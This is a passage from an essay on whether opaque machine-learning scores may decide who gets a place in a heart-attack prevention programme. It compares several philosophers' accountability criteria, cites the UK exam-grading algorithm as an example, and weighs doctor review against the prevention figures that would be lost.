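Pamuk wants officials to justify the choices made in building and adopting a system. They would have to say what it aims to maximise, how its designers trained it and who gains or loses. Her most successful example is the algorithm that set British school-leavers' grades when the pandemic cancelled their exams, although it did not use machine learning. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, so people could connect particular choices to particular losses. After protests, the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. Pamuk argues that the algorithm had broken no law and would have met Lazar's criteria.

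Officials can give this kind of account even when the feature has no name. The health service could explain why it aims to prevent heart attacks instead of, for example, adding years of life, and it could publish how many places went to women or to poor people. The applicant could then campaign with others against the policy, but she would still have no reason for the decision in her own case.

Pamuk's approach also relies on people recognising that they share a grievance. The students knew which kind of school they attended. People who share a nameless feature don't know they belong to a group, so they can't organise even if they bear most of the losses. The service would have to look for such groups itself, for example by checking whether some low scorers later had more heart attacks than the network predicted.

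### Using the score to start a search

Buijsman would limit the role of opaque systems in final decisions. He describes a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests which tests to run and leaves the diagnosis to the doctors, who can then explain it entirely by the test results. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system checked for cancer independently, and a warning from either led to more tests. Buijsman also describes a health insurer that automatically pays claims with high scores. Employees review the rest without AI assistance, so a person can always explain a refusal.

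The insurer's arrangement works because paying one claim doesn't prevent it from paying another. But the health service has only 1,000 places, so if it automatically accepted the highest scorers, each would take a place from somebody else. The applicant could still be refused because of the nameless feature, even if an official had reviewed her case and given her other reasons.

The service could instead use the scores only to decide whom doctors should examine more closely, and then allocate every place based on the doctors' findings. The applicant would get reasons she could check and dispute, but the programme might prevent fewer heart attacks. If ordinary tests could confirm only half of the network's advantage over the checklist, the programme would prevent about 45 instead of 50. Doctors who know someone has a high score may find a reason because they expect one. To guard against this,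 they should examine a mixture of high and low scorers without knowing which are which.

### When the score may decide

None of these writers discusses machine-only concepts specifically, so the conditions in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | The score may decide if | It may not decide if |
|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | The person can still plan and can challenge her own result | The result is final and depends on a feature nobody can describe |
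| Lazar | The community can confirm that officials have authority and use the score properly | Nobody can confirm this, unless the benefit is overwhelming |
| London and Krishnan | It gives better results without unfair differences between groups | Another method does better, or the outcomes are discriminatory |
| Babic and colleagues | It is reliable, and its effects or the process have an acceptable moral justification | Nobody can give such a justification |
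| Pamuk | Officials defend its aims and effects in public, and citizens can hold them responsible | Only experts can scrutinise it |
| Buijsman | It grants a benefit and nobody needs to contest the result | It largely replaces a decision to refuse, leaving people only to check its output |

The arguments of London, Krishnan, and Babic and colleagues would probably allow the score to decide in the heart programme. Lazar's might allow it after enough checks, and Pamuk's after a public defence of the policy. Vredenburgh's and Buijsman's would rule it out in its present form. The disagreement matters less when little is at stake. For example, few people would demand a reason if a nameless feature decided who received a free eye test.

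The stakes are high, and the applicant has a fair complaint even if the trial is sound. She loses out under a policy that mostly helps other people, and she can't examine the reason for the decision against her. The service could partly address her complaint by reserving 100 places for people who appeal and having doctors fill them on stated grounds, without seeing the scores. If each method kept its average success rate, the programme would prevent about 49 heart attacks instead of 50.
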